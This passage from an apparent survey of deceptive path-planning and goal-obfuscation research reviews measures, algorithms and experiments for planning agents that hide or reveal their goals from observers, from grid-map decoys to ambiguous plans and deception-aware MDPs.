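The two rows of 100% follow from the definitions and did not need an experiment. An agent's progress towards any goal can never exceed the distance it has travelled. On a shortest path to the decoy, its progress towards the decoy equals that distance, so its progress towards the real goal can at most match it. After the decoy, progress towards the real goal catches up only at the tipping point. The pruned search can always use this route, so it never fails and its path is never longer. The experiment was needed to measure how much shorter the pruned path is on realistic maps, and how often the direct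 paths fail.

A simple case shows why they fail. On open ground, the earlier costs of 10, 8 and 6 form a right-angled triangle with the decoy at the right angle. The direct path through the tipping point has a length of about 12.2, compared with 10 for the straight line to the real goal and 14 for the path via the decoy. The decoy leads all the way to the tipping point, so the path is strongly deceptive. If the two goals trade places, the real goal is 8 from the start. The direct path runs through the same tipping point and the agent still makes 6 units of progress, but the real goal leads slightly from just after the start until the two goals tie. On open ground with two goals, the direct path is deceptive only if the decoy is closer to the start than the real goal is.

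The extra distance that deception requires also depends on the shape of the map. On a grid without diagonal moves or obstacles, a shortest path to the real goal can always pass through a tipping point, as the route four squares north did. With two goals, a path can therefore achieve the greatest possible extent without being any longer. The 15% is an average for two game maps with random decoys, and other maps could give very different figures.

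### What the measures leave out

All three measures depend on the model of the observer, because the model determines which steps are truthful. In the example with costs of 10, 8 and 6, an observer who always bets on the nearest goal would switch to the real goal at a cost of 3 from it, halfway between the goals, rather than 4. Masters and Sardina checked their paths with the same kind of cost-based recogniser they had planned against. They did not test whether the paths would fool people, or other kinds of program, for as long.

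Dey, Ruggerio and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing a Model-Agnostic Measure of Graph Counterdeceptiveness via Reattachment*, avoid the problem by leaving out probabilities. Their measure is for a guard who can design the roads of a base or an airport. They define the last deceptive point as the last place from which the agent could still reach another target. The distance from there to the agent's target is the warning the guard is guaranteed, however the agent behaves. They prove that the best network is a tree of one-way roads. Finding the best tree is computationally hard, but a method that repeatedly detaches a branch and reattaches it elsewhere lengthened the warning up to 40-fold compared with the best starting tree. The measure has little use without a one-way rule, because an agent that can turn round can always reach every target, which leaves the guard with no guaranteed warning.

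Density is flawed too, because it ignores the length of the path. A path with ten truthful steps has a density of 0.1 whether it is 12 steps long or 1,000. Density also depends on how finely the map is divided. Splitting each square into four gives the same route about twice as many truthful steps, and so about half the density.

Extent does not measure anything before the last deceptive point. The direct path with the goals exchanged has the greatest possible extent, yet it is truthful for nearly all of the way to that point. This early truthfulness would be harmless against an observer who keeps revising a guess until the end. But the first truthful step matters more than the last deceptive one against an assassin who sets out as soon as one destination looks most likely, and on this path the assassin would head to the right place almost immediately.

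The three measures would partly cover one another's gaps, but Masters and Sardina left combining them into a single index to later work, along with any planning by magnitude.

### Planning by magnitude

Three years later, Kai Xu's group at China's National University of Defense Technology took up magnitude in *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020). Their planner gives every place on the map a magnitude and looks for the path with the highest total, within a distance limit. Each stretch of road adds its length times (1 + magnitude) to the total. The magnitude can be the simulation score, the entropy or a weighted mix of the two.

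The distance limit is a practical advance, because a real convoy has limited fuel and time. But the total increases with the length of a stretch as well as with how deceptive it is. If the limit is generous, the planner uses up the spare distance by going round in circles. Path completion was meant to discourage this behaviour, which would look odd to a human guard watching the road.

Xu and colleagues object that the last deceptive point takes only one decoy into account, while their planner uses all of them. Their objection applies to the tipping point that the older methods aim for, but not to pruning, which checks each place against every candidate goal.

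They compared the methods on benchmark maps with two to five candidate goals, using a recogniser that takes into account more of the agent's route than the cost formula does. They allowed their own planner the same distance as the direct path. Going via the decoy worked best in the first half of the journey, but then lost its effect faster than any other method because the recogniser switched its prediction as soon as the agent left the decoy, as Masters and Sardina had expected a human to do. The 100% in their table for the route via the decoy therefore depends on an observer with no memory of the route.

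Pruning performed best of the older methods. An equal mix of simulation and dissimulation beat pruning in every setting, and simulation alone did about as well as pruning or better. Dissimulation alone beat pruning only with more than three goals. Against dissimulation, the recogniser's accuracy score fell from about 0.8 with two goals to below 0.5 with five. Part of that fall is because five goals are harder to guess among than two, but the comparison with pruning is still fair because pruned paths faced the same recogniser with the same number of goals.

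### Large maps

Planning by magnitude is slow. On an 11-by-11 grid, the simulation path took 0.85 seconds and the pruned path 0.07. On the large maps in a follow-up paper, calculating the magnitudes took 9,038 seconds on average, or about two and a half hours, before the search for a path could begin. (One of these maps had 8,895 places and 66,783 connections.)

*Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a faster method that starts by shrinking the map. It merges each k by k block of squares into a single square, which is passable if at least half of the original squares are. The program plans a deceptive path on the small map and transfers the points along it to a sparse network that links the corners of obstacles on the full map. It then plans again on that network, and an ordinary shortest-path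 search can fill in the gaps.

The table gives results for 50 problems, each with two decoys. The last three columns show the percentage of paths still deceptive at three points before the last deceptive point.

| Method | Preparation | Planning | 10% | 50% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, full map | 9,038 s | 43.1 s | 100 | 96 | 86 |
| Simulation, k = 2 | 1,112 s | 9.9 s | 96 | 92 | 80 |
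| Simulation, k = 8 | 2.9 s | 7.9 s | 98 | 70 | 52 |
| Mix, full map | 9,038 s | 35.3 s | 98 | 94 | 92 |
| Mix, k = 2 | 1,112 s | 9.5 s | 96 | 88 | 82 |
| Mix, k = 8 | 2.9 s | 5.6 s | 96 | 80 | 60 |

Halving the map's height and width cuts preparation time to about an eighth and loses 2 to 6 percentage points of deception for simulation. At k = 8, preparation takes three seconds, but nearly half of the simulation paths have become truthful by the last checkpoint. The losses fall mostly near the end of the path, where deception matters most to the deceiver. The mixed strategy loses less deception than simulation as the map shrinks. Dissimulation loses the least at k = 8, but it is also the least deceptive on the full map. At the last checkpoint, its share of deceptive paths falls from 56% on the full map to 30%.

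### From paths to any planning task

Someone might also infer goals from actions that don't involve moving across a map, such as a robot stacking blocks into words or a firm shipping parcels. In these tasks, there may be no obvious distance between one goal and another. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (2023), by Price, Pereira and colleagues including Masters, extended both the measures and the methods to planning tasks in general.

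Price and colleagues define a truthful action without reference to an observer. An action is truthful if it is the first action of some optimal plan from the current state to the real goal, and deceptive otherwise. Masters and Sardina had earlier treated a step that leaves two goals tied as deceptive. Price and colleagues call it truthful if it is also an efficient step towards the real goal, because an observer who still considers the real goal possible does not believe anything false.

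Deceptive quantity is the share of a plan's actions that are deceptive. Deception cost is the share of the plan's cost that exceeds the cost of an optimal plan. The deception score is deceptive quantity divided by deception cost, or zero if the plan costs no more than an optimal one.

The methods send the agent to some intermediate state first and then on to the real goal by an optimal plan. They choose that state in one of three ways:

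- A landmark is something that every plan for a goal must achieve at some point, such as picking up the key to a locked room. One method first achieves the decoy that has the most landmarks in common with the real goal. Others collect only the shared landmarks first, or order the landmarks so that those unique to the real goal come last.
- A centroid is the state with the lowest average cost to all the goals.
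- A minimum covering state is the state from which the most expensive goal is as cheap as possible.

Centroids and covering states keep the agent central among the possible goals, so the observer cannot tell where it will go next. If the planner leaves the real goal out of the calculation, the agent moves towards the middle of the decoys. The planner can also base the calculation on just two goals, the real one and the one nearest the start.

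In an example with coloured keys and padlocks, an optimal plan costs 24. Going first to the decoy with the most similar landmarks costs 48 and includes 14 deceptive actions, for a score of 0.58. Collecting only the shared keys first costs 30 and includes 4 deceptive actions, for a score of 0.67.

Price and colleagues tested twelve methods, plus the familiar one of going via the nearest decoy, on ten problems in each of three domains: a grid with keys and padlocks, stacking blocks, and logistics with trucks and aircraft. Each problem had three candidate goals. They ran two goal recognition programs on the plans. The first, called mirroring, compares the cost of an ideal plan for each goal with the cost of a plan that includes what the agent has done so far. The second also uses landmarks. The table gives the share of each plan during which the programs failed to rank the real goal first.

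| Plan | Grid: cost | Grid: misled, mirroring / with landmarks | Grid: score | Logistics: cost | Logistics: misled, mirroring / with landmarks | Logistics: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 6.8 | 72% / 31% | 0 | 13.7 | 44% / 40% | 0 |
| Via the nearest decoy | 14.0 | 92% / 83% | 0.50 | 21.3 | 90% / 91% | 0.72 |
| Via the decoy with the most similar landmarks | 15.6 | 88% / 85% | 0.50 | 22.3 | 90% / 91% | 0.72 |
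| Via the centroid of the decoys | 11.6 | 85% / 73% | 0.40 | 22.9 | 83% / 78% | 0.74 |
| Via the covering state of the real goal and the goal nearest the start | 8.2 | 85% / 75% | 0.10 | 16.0 | 69% / 54% | 0.85 |

Visiting a decoy misled the programs for longest, but it roughly doubled the plan's cost on the grid and raised it by more than half in logistics. The results were similar for stacking blocks, where the optimal plan had a cost of 8.0 and the two decoy methods had costs of 17.7 and 21.9, misleading mirroring for 87% and 89% of the plan. The landmark method was little more deceptive than the nearest decoy, although in logistics it took about half as long to compute, 1.4 seconds against 2.6. Finding a centroid in logistics could take two and a half minutes.

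Price and colleagues conclude that centroids and covering states performed best in logistics. These methods had the best deception scores, but the decoy methods misled the recognition programs for much more of the plan. When every action costs 1, as in their examples, plan length cancels out of the formula and the score is the number of deceptive actions divided by the extra cost, so a plan with one deceptive action can score as high as a plan with a hundred.

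On a plain grid the score hardly varies. A step that lies on no optimal path takes the agent one square farther from its goal, so the agent wastes that step and another to make up for it. Any plan with deceptive steps then scores exactly 0.5. (One worked example in the paper gives 0.8, but its figures imply a plan of five actions where the shortest plan has six.) Keys and padlocks complicate this a little, since picking up a useless key may waste only one action. Even so, all the average scores for the grid are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if each of the ten plans had scored either 0.5 or 0.

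The strict definition of a deceptive action also misses much of what fools an observer. Optimal plans contain no deceptive actions, yet on the grid, mirroring failed to rank the real goal first for 72% of their length. Plans using the covering state of the real goal and the goal nearest the start had the lowest nonzero score on the grid. Their cost was only 21% higher than that of optimal plans, but the landmark program was wrong for 75% of the plan, compared with 31% for optimal plans.

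## Plans that fit several goals at once, 2014 to 2020

Even the shortest plans in Price and colleagues' experiments often hid their goals, because efficient routes to different goals tend to start the same way. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) had already studied this overlap from the observer's side in *Goal Recognition Design*. They changed the environment so that agents would reveal their goals sooner, rather than improving the program that infers goals.

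Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one on each side. A passenger on a shortest route can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right. They call this number the hall's worst-case distinctiveness, meaning the largest number of steps an agent can take while still on a shortest route to at least two goals. A single barrier in front of the entrance reduces it to zero, because passengers then have to turn at once. The barrier makes neither route longer, a condition Keren and colleagues set for every change.

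Checking every shortest route would take too long on a large map, so they turn the calculation into a planning problem. Two agents start together, each heading for a different goal, and every step they take together slightly reduces their combined step count. A planner that minimizes this count will separate them as late as possible. The reduction must be too small to make a detour from a shortest route worthwhile, which in the airport means less than a sixth of a step. The number of shared steps is the answer for that pair of goals, and the program repeats the calculation for every other pair.

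This first version assumes that agents take shortest routes and that the observer sees every action. Keren, Gal and Karpas relaxed the first assumption in 2015 and the second in *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* (2016), which also lets the designer choose where to put sensors. Later in 2016, their *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments* addressed how an agent can use the observer's limited view to hide its goal. As *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, 2020) describes the method, the agent picks, for each goal, a plan whose signals also fit some other goal for as many steps as possible. The agent thus exploits the worst-case distinctiveness that the guard tries to reduce.

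### What the observer can rule out

A plan of this kind hides the goal for only part of its length. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) looked for plans that leave several goals possible even after the last action. The convoy could never follow such a plan, because its observer sees where it stops. These plans require an observer whose sensors cannot distinguish some outcomes.

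In their framework, an observation function assigns one signal to each combination of an action and the state it leads to, and many combinations can share a signal. The observer knows the starting state at least roughly, the available actions, the candidate goals and the observation function, but receives only the signals. It uses them to maintain a set of states that the world could be in. After each signal, the observer works out where every possible action would lead from each state in the set, and keeps the results that would have produced that signal. It does not assign probabilities to the states, but only tracks which ones are possible.

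Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati's 2019 version of the same paper illustrates this with a port. An informant knows what is in the port at the start and reports each time a crate goes onto the ship or new cargo arrives, but cannot identify the crates. If the port loads a crate before the new cargo arrives, the observer can use the known stock to work out which crate it was. If the cargo arrives first, the crate on the ship could be an old one or a new one. The two plans have the same actions and the same cost.

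A plan is k-ambiguous if it reaches the real goal and the observer's final set contains states that satisfy at least k of the candidate goals. It is j-legible if the final set leaves at most j of them possible. Kulkarni and colleagues present the two as opposites, but only k-ambiguity has to hold throughout the plan. If a complete sequence of signals fits plans for k goals, then so does every earlier part of it, and the observer cannot rule out any of those goals along the way. A j-legible plan may reveal the goal only with its last action, whereas legible robot motion is meant to reveal it early. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, a survey of this field, note that legibility is more useful while a plan is under way, since the final state often reveals the goal anyway.

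The framework also covers an observer who already knows the goal, such as a guard who knows where a delivery is going but not how it will get there. An ℓ-diverse plan produces signals that fit at least ℓ plans for that goal, any two of which differ by at least a set amount. One measure of the difference is the share of the two plans' actions that appear in only one of them. For a friendly observer, an m-similar plan produces signals that fit at least m plans that are all close to one another, so the observer can tell roughly what the agent will do.

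### One search for hiding and showing

The same search program finds both ambiguous and legible plans. It builds plans one action at a time, and for each unfinished plan it stores the real state of the world and the set of states the observer considers possible. The two uses differ only in the goal test, which decides when a plan is finished, and the heuristic, which estimates how promising an unfinished plan is. Let d be the estimated distance to a goal and n the number of candidate goals.

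- For a k-ambiguous plan, the search stops when the agent has reached its goal and the observer's set also contains k − 1 decoy goals. The heuristic is d(real goal) + d(k − 1 decoys), with the second distance measured from the observer's set.
- For a j-legible plan, it stops when the agent has reached its goal and at least n − j other goals are absent from the observer's set. The heuristic is d(real goal) + d(j − 1 other goals) − d(n − j goals to exclude).

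Low values are better, so the minus sign steers the search away from the goals the observer should rule out. The shared method is also why *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book mostly about making AI systems understandable, includes a chapter on obfuscation.

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. The problem is difficult because it requires planning over sets of states. Five yes-or-no facts give 2⁵ = 32 states, but 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sets of states the observer might consider possible. In the worst case, the shortest suitable plan passes through a large share of these sets. The researchers show that the problem is at least as hard as planning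 for an agent with no sensors, which was already known to be EXPSPACE-complete.

The proof depends on legibility, though, because it uses a case in which the observer has to rule out a second goal. To confirm this, the planner must check every state in the observer's set. Ambiguity alone is easier because the planner only has to find one possible course of events for each of the k goals. It can do this by following k copies of the world that always give the same signals. This is ordinary planning with k times as many facts, and it needs far less memory in the worst case.

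### Four blocks and a kitchen

One of the 2018 examples starts with a tower of blocks B, C, A and D, from top to bottom. The real goal is to have A on B, and the decoy goals are B on C and D on C. The observer can tell whether the robot is picking a block up from the table, putting one down, taking one off another block or stacking one, but not which block.

The shortest plan has six actions. The robot puts B on the table, puts C on the table and moves A onto B. An observer who knows the starting tower can follow every move up to the last one, because there is only ever one block to unstack. At the end, A could be on B, on C or back on D. Neither decoy goal is possible, so the observer can identify the real one.

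The 3-ambiguous plan adds six more actions. The robot picks up C and puts it down, does the same with D, and then stacks C on D. All three goals now fit the signals. The robot could have put A back on D and finished by stacking B on C, or it could have put A on B and finished by stacking D on C. Kulkarni and colleagues call the extra actions "time-wasting". Four of them, picking up C and D and putting them down again, change nothing, so the plan would be just as ambiguous with eight actions. The search is greedy and does not look for the shortest ambiguous plan.

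A plan can keep three goals possible without making them equally probable. The shortest plans take 0 actions for B on C, which was already true at the start, 6 for A on B and 8 for D on C. Every plan that fits the signals takes 12 actions, which is 12, 6 and 4 more than the respective goals need. With β = 1, the cost formula gives D on C a probability of 0.88, A on B 0.12 and B on C almost nothing. Here the observer would consider a decoy most likely, which helps the agent, but with other goals the same calculation could make the real one most likely.

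Kulkarni and colleagues also give a 12-action plan for an observer who can see which block the robot is holding. They present it as 3-ambiguous as well, but the robot never lifts D in this plan, so the observer can rule out D on C. If the observer knows the goal and the robot wants to hide its actions, the robot adds two actions by stacking C on B and taking it off again before finishing.

The kitchen demonstration used a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, that had to add sugar to a cup. The person watching knew that it would add either sugar or salt. The robot's table held a labelled container of salt and an unlabelled container of sugar, and another table held a labelled container of sugar. To hide the ingredient, the robot asked the person to stir, then picked up the unlabelled container and poured. The signals were that the person was inattentive and that the robot picked up and then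 poured an ingredient. To show the ingredient, the robot asked the person to pass the labelled sugar, and both signals about the ingredient then identified it as sugar. Both plans had three actions.

In Whaley's terms, this is closer to masking than to using a decoy, and an agent on a fully visible map cannot deceive this way. But the demonstration did not test whether asking people to stir distracts them, as the person's inattention is written into the description of the action.

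### Time and wasted actions

The two versions of the paper report different experiments, both on standard planning problems. In 2018 the program had to keep all five candidate goals possible to hide the real one, or leave at most three possible to show it. In 2019 the numbers were three and two. The table gives averages. (In the storage problems, a hoist moves crates. In the gripper problems, a robot carries objects between rooms. Driverlog is a delivery task in which drivers have to walk to their trucks.)

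| Experiment | Hiding: time | Hiding: actions | Showing: time | Showing: actions | Shortest plan: actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018, blocks | 32 s | 9.3 | 204 s | 6.9 | not reported |
| 2018, storage | 38 s | 7.8 | 14 s | 5.3 | not reported |
| 2018, gripper | 56 s | 6.9 | 383 s | 6.8 | not reported |
| 2019, blocks | 197 s | 12.3 | 214 s | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| 2019, logistics | 206 s | 28.6 | 248 s | 27.3 | 23.7 |
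| 2019, driverlog | 145 s | 14.3 | 186 s | 13.5 | 11.2 |

Kulkarni and colleagues concluded in 2018 that ambiguous plans are longer than legible ones because they include time-wasting actions. The difference is clear in the blocks and storage domains but negligible in gripper. Three of the 15 legible problems in blocks and one of the 10 in gripper had no solution. When the observer's sensors are weak, the agent may have no plan that lets even a friendly observer rule out enough goals.

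The 2019 results are more informative because they include the shortest plans for comparison. Making the goal ambiguous lengthened plans by 21 to 28%, and making it legible lengthened them by a similar 15 to 29%. Computing time rose much more, from between 1 and 8 seconds for a shortest plan to several minutes. These averages are too favourable because they leave out the 25 problems, out of 150, on which the program reached its 20-minute limit.

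### An observer who reruns the planner

The 2018 method can fail if the observer has a copy of the program. The program always produces the same plan from the same input, so the observer can run it once for each candidate goal and compare the results with the signals it received. If only one run matches, the observer has found the real goal, even though the signals fit several goals. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledged that their plans are ambiguous only if the observer has no access to the planning process, and suggested adding random noise to the heuristic.

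Kulkarni also worked on this problem with other collaborators, including Klenk, in *Resource Bounded Goal Obfuscation in Adversarial Environments* (2018). Bernardini and colleagues credit Kulkarni's 2018 work with defining secure obfuscation, under which the agent is no worse off if the observer knows the algorithm and reruns it with various goals.

The 2019 version of the framework achieves this in four steps:

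1. The agent draws decoys at random to form a set of k goals that includes the real one.
2. It picks one goal from the set at random and runs the planner as if that were the real goal.
3. It keeps the sequence of signals that the plan would produce and throws the plan away.
4. From all the plans that would produce the same signals, it selects one that reaches the real goal.

An observer who reruns the program can at best discover which goal the agent picked in step 2. That goal is the real one with probability 1/k, regardless of the observer's computing power. The protection made the program 28% slower on driverlog, 29% on logistics and 60% on blocks, mainly because the program has to track every plan that fits the signals. A faster version, which tracks only the possible states, sometimes returned a plan that did not work.

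The figure of 1/k assumes that the k goals were equally probable beforehand, and it applies to a single task. If the agent pursues the same goal repeatedly and draws new decoys each time, only the real goal is certain to be in every set. With five candidates and sets of three, each decoy has a one in two chance of being drawn each time, and so a one in eight chance of appearing in three sets in a row. An observer who can tell from the signals which goals were in each set would soon have few candidates left. The agent could prevent this by dividing the goals into fixed groups and always hiding a goal among the others in its group.

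### Routes that the observer may know

Bernardini and colleagues wanted protection that would last even if the observer learned the agent's habits over many journeys. They returned to movement on a map, where the observer sees the agent perfectly in some places and not at all in others. This setting is harder for the agent than Kulkarni's because a sighting reveals exactly where it is.

The agent chooses a set of paths in advance, with at least one path to every destination it might want to reach, and assumes that the observer knows the set. On each journey it picks at random from the paths to its destination. The observer can identify the destination once all the paths in the set that match what it has seen lead to the same place. The distance left to travel from that point is called the disclosing distance. Given a limit on how much longer than the shortest route a path may be, the program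 finds the set that minimizes the largest disclosing distance. It can also find the set that adds the least travel while keeping this distance below a given value.

Bernardini and colleagues prove that the best set of paths can always be built from two patterns. If two destinations are close together, the agent takes the same route towards both and turns off at the last moment. A destination with no near neighbour needs three paths. All three first approach the isolated destination, where one ends. The other two continue together to a pair of neighbouring destinations before they separate. Bernardini and colleagues compare the first pattern to dissimulation and the second to simulation.

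However large its budget, the agent cannot reduce the disclosing distance below a limit set by the two goals that are easiest to reach from a common point. In the earlier example with costs of 10, 8 and 6, the two goals are 6 apart, so the agent can keep both possible until it is about 3 from each. The naive observer would have favoured the real goal once the agent was 4 away from it. An observer who knows the set of paths has no reason to expect the agent to be efficient, so they learn nothing from a detour that the agent would make for either goal.

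On a 10-by-10 grid with four destinations, Bernardini and colleagues compared their paths with a set built by the 2016 method of Keren and colleagues, which finds the most ambiguous path for each goal separately. One destination was isolated, and an observer who had learned the separate paths would recognise an agent heading there from its first step. With Bernardini and colleagues' set, which required no extra steps, that agent could take four steps before revealing its destination.

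The three-path pattern works only if the agent sometimes travels to the neighbouring pair by way of the isolated destination, which makes some journeys longer to protect others. The disclosing distance also treats a destination as disclosed only when the observer can be certain of it. In the grid example, the isolated destination has one path and each of the two neighbouring ones has three. Suppose that all four destinations are equally probable, that the agent is equally likely to take any of the paths to its destination, and that the observer sees it on the shared route to the isolated one. The probability that the agent will stop there is 1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 0.6. The destination is still undisclosed by this measure, but the assassin from the convoy problem would probably go there. Keeping three or more destinations possible until late would reduce this danger. Bernardini and colleagues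 mention such a requirement but do not solve it.

The method is fast enough for real maps. With 12 destinations, it took less than four minutes on average on a grid of 40,000 squares and about six on a map of Denver. Costs fell sharply at certain disclosing distances, where the paths could separate at a lower-cost point. They also fell as more places were hidden from the observer.

### Informing a friend and confusing an enemy

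Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, extended their framework to an agent watched by a friend and an enemy at the same time. The agent's actions must make its goal clear to the friend while hiding it from the enemy. The two observers have different sensors, and the agent knows what each can detect.

In one example, factories A and B each hold two packages, and a truck delivers two of the four, so there are six possible pairs. The enemy sees only that the truck loads packages, so it considers all six pairs possible whichever ones the truck takes. The friend has a barcode database that shows which factory a package came from, but not which package it is. If the truck takes both packages from A, the friend knows exactly which pair it has. If it takes one from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs.

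The measure of success is the number of goals the enemy still considers possible minus the number the friend considers possible, divided by n − 1. Taking both packages from A scores (6 − 1) / 5 = 1, the maximum, and taking one from each scores (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.4. The maximum is available in this example because the truck seems free to choose which packages to deliver. In the formal problem the real goal is fixed, and a truck that needed a particular package from each factory could score at most 0.4.

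Kulkarni and colleagues compared two ways of finding such plans. The first describes every action, state and belief with yes-or-no variables and uses a solver to find the highest-scoring plan within a fixed number of steps. The second is the search from their earlier framework, which requires a plan to fit at least a set number of goals from the enemy's view and at most a set number from the friend's. On three small problems, including moving through an 8-by-8 grid, the solver got better scores but took longer and produced longer plans. It could not handle the benchmark problems Blocks, Logistics and Driverlog.

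On those three, the search averaged scores of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36. Each problem had five candidate goals, so a score of 0.25 means that the enemy had one more goal to consider than the friend. Planning for one observer and ignoring the other did worse, and sometimes left the friend with more possible goals than the enemy. Even this modest advantage depended on the friend having better information. In these problems, the friend's signals included some detail about the objects involved, while the enemy's gave only the type of action. If both observers have the same sensors and background knowledge, any plan leaves them with the same possible goals. The agent therefore has to give its friend an advantage beforehand, such as the barcode database or an agreed code.

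## Deceiving under chance and within a budget, from 2018

The planners described so far assume that each action has a certain result, although traffic can delay a convoy on any road. Most of them also maximize deception or aim for a set amount, without accounting for how much a false belief benefits the agent. *Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) addressed both problems with an MDP in which the agent's reward depends on what the observer believes.

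### A reward that depends on the observer's belief

Ornik and Topcu's belief-induced reward, L(s, B, a), depends on the state s, the observer's current belief B and the agent's action a. The observer only revises its belief after each of the agent's moves, by a rule that may involve chance. If the rule depends only on the current belief and the latest move, each pair of a state and a belief can be treated as a single state of a larger MDP. Standard methods then find the best policy.

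This makes a separate measure of deceptiveness unnecessary, because the agent misleads the observer exactly when doing so raises its expected total reward. The drawback is the size of the larger problem. A map with 1,000 places and five candidate goals gives 5,000 pairs of place and belief if the observer always believes in exactly one goal. If the observer instead holds a probability for each goal, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so Ornik and Topcu restrict their MDPs to finite sets of beliefs.

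In the main example, robbers on a grid are heading for one of three banks. The cops see every move but do not know which bank is the target. For each step the robbers spend in the target bank, they gain 10 if the cops believe the target is another bank and lose 10 if the cops believe it is the right one. After each move, the cops keep their belief with probability 0.9. Otherwise, they choose at random among the banks that the robbers have just moved closer to or are standing in.

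If the robbers take the shortest path to the bank and stay there, the cops eventually identify the correct bank, and the average reward per step falls towards −10, the lowest possible. Under the optimal policy, the robbers stay until the cops identify the bank, then lose 10 and leave. They feint towards another bank until the cops believe it is the target, then return to the first. In 100 simulated runs of 2,000 steps, this policy earned about 3.9 per step. It could not have earned close to 10, because the cops take at least ten steps on average to give up a correct belief, about as long as they take to form it.

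When Ornik and Topcu banned the robbers from both of the other banks, the robbers' reward fell considerably. Banning them from only one made almost no difference, because they could still feint towards the other.

The robbers may lack three kinds of knowledge about the cops:

- What the cops believe. The robbers then keep a probability for each possible belief and update it with the cops' rule. The best policy is hard to compute exactly, so Ornik and Topcu used an approximation that weights the best action for each belief by the probability of that belief.
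- How the cops revise their belief. In the test, the robbers knew only that the probability of a revision was between 0.05 and 0.2, and they planned for the worst case.
- What the cops do with their belief, which determines the payoffs. The robbers knew only that a successful step in the bank would earn between 1 and 20, and they planned for the lowest figure.

The robbers lost the most reward when they didn't know the cops' belief, though they still did far better than by going straight to the bank. In the other two cases they earned about 3.5 per step instead of 3.9. Ornik and Topcu explain that the loss is small because the best behaviour hardly changes, since the robbers should wait, leave, feint and return whatever the exact numbers are. Robbers can lose more by being confident in a wrong estimate. Those who planned for a revision probability of exactly 0.1 lost a lot of reward when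 the true figure differed from it by more than 0.1.

In the second example, the observer knows the goal but not always where the agent is. The agent moves on a 5-by-5 grid and earns more the closer it is to its goal, up to 10 per step at the goal. It earns nothing while the observer's estimate of its position is correct or one square off. The agent can camouflage a move at a cost of 5, which leaves a 10% chance that the observer sees it.

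The optimal agent approaches the goal under camouflage and stays there camouflaged until the observer finds it. It then walks away openly so that the observer can follow it, turns round, and comes back under camouflage. A camouflaged step earns a net reward of 5 at the goal, 0 on the next square, and a negative amount farther away, so the agent accepts a loss on the hidden walk back in order to earn more at the goal. Everything the observer sees in this example is true, and the agent deceives it by letting a sighting go out of date.

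Both tricks work indefinitely because the observer doesn't remember earlier rounds. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge this and name observers with better learning methods as the next problem to solve.

### An observer who expects some inefficiency

In both examples the agent's moves have predictable results, and only the observer's belief changes by chance. Savas and colleagues plan for moves with uncertain results and for an observer who assigns a probability to each goal. Those probabilities, like the ones from the cost formula, depend only on the agent's start and current position, so the planning problem is no larger than the map and doesn't involve an infinite set of beliefs.

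For each candidate goal, the observer works out how an agent with that goal would behave. It expects the agent to reach the goal with the highest possible probability and, within that limit, to follow the policy with the lowest expected sum of

γₒᵗ · [c(s, a) − α · H(π(s))]

where t counts the steps, γₒ is a discount factor, c is the cost of an action, and H(π(s)) is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in state s. Subtracting the entropy applies the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume no more order in someone's behaviour than there is reason to expect. At α = 0 the observer expects perfect efficiency, and as α grows it expects more and more random detours. A high α therefore has the same effect as a low β in the cost formula.

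Savas and colleagues then give every place on the map a penalty, which depends on the kind of deception:

- For exaggeration, the penalty is 1 + P(real goal) − P(leading decoy). It is 0 when the observer is certain of a decoy, 1 when the two are tied, and 2 when the observer is certain of the real goal.
- For ambiguity, the penalty is the sum of |P(G) − P(G′)| over all pairs of goals. It is 0 when all the goals are equally probable.

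A second discount factor, γₐ, can shrink the penalties of places far from the start. The penalties are unchanged at γₐ = 1, and long feints incur a smaller penalty at lower values.

### Two linear programs

The agent needs the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. Savas and colleagues find it with linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the expected visits x(s, a), meaning how many times the agent can expect to take action a in state s. With g(s) for the penalty, the program minimises Σ g(s) · x(s, a) under two constraints:

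- The agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, counting the start as one entry.
- The probability of reaching the real goal must be as high as any policy could make it.

The solution gives a policy directly. In each state, the agent chooses an action with a probability equal to that action's share of the state's expected visits. The result is the best policy overall because solving a linear program, unlike gradient descent, cannot get stuck in a local optimum.

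The agent can still wander for any number of steps among places where the penalty is zero. Savas and colleagues therefore solve another linear program, which minimises the expected number of steps while holding the total penalty at the minimum just found.

This removes only wandering that doesn't affect the total penalty. The grid from the first section shows how much wandering can remain. Suppose A is the real goal, γₐ is 1 and the observer uses the cost formula. With two goals, the exaggeration penalty is twice the probability of the real goal. The agent goes some number of squares east, then four north, then west to A.

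| Squares east | Steps in all | Total penalty, β = 1 | Total penalty, β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 6.76 | 6.24 |
| 1 | 8 | 4.95 | 7.02 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.42 | 7.44 |
| 3 | 12 | 4.34 | 7.66 |
| 4 | 14 | 4.32 | 7.75 |

At β = 1, the 10-step route achieves 96% of the possible reduction in the penalty. The linear programs would still select the 14-step route, because its total is about 0.1 lower and no shorter route matches that total. An agent with limited fuel therefore needs an additional constraint.

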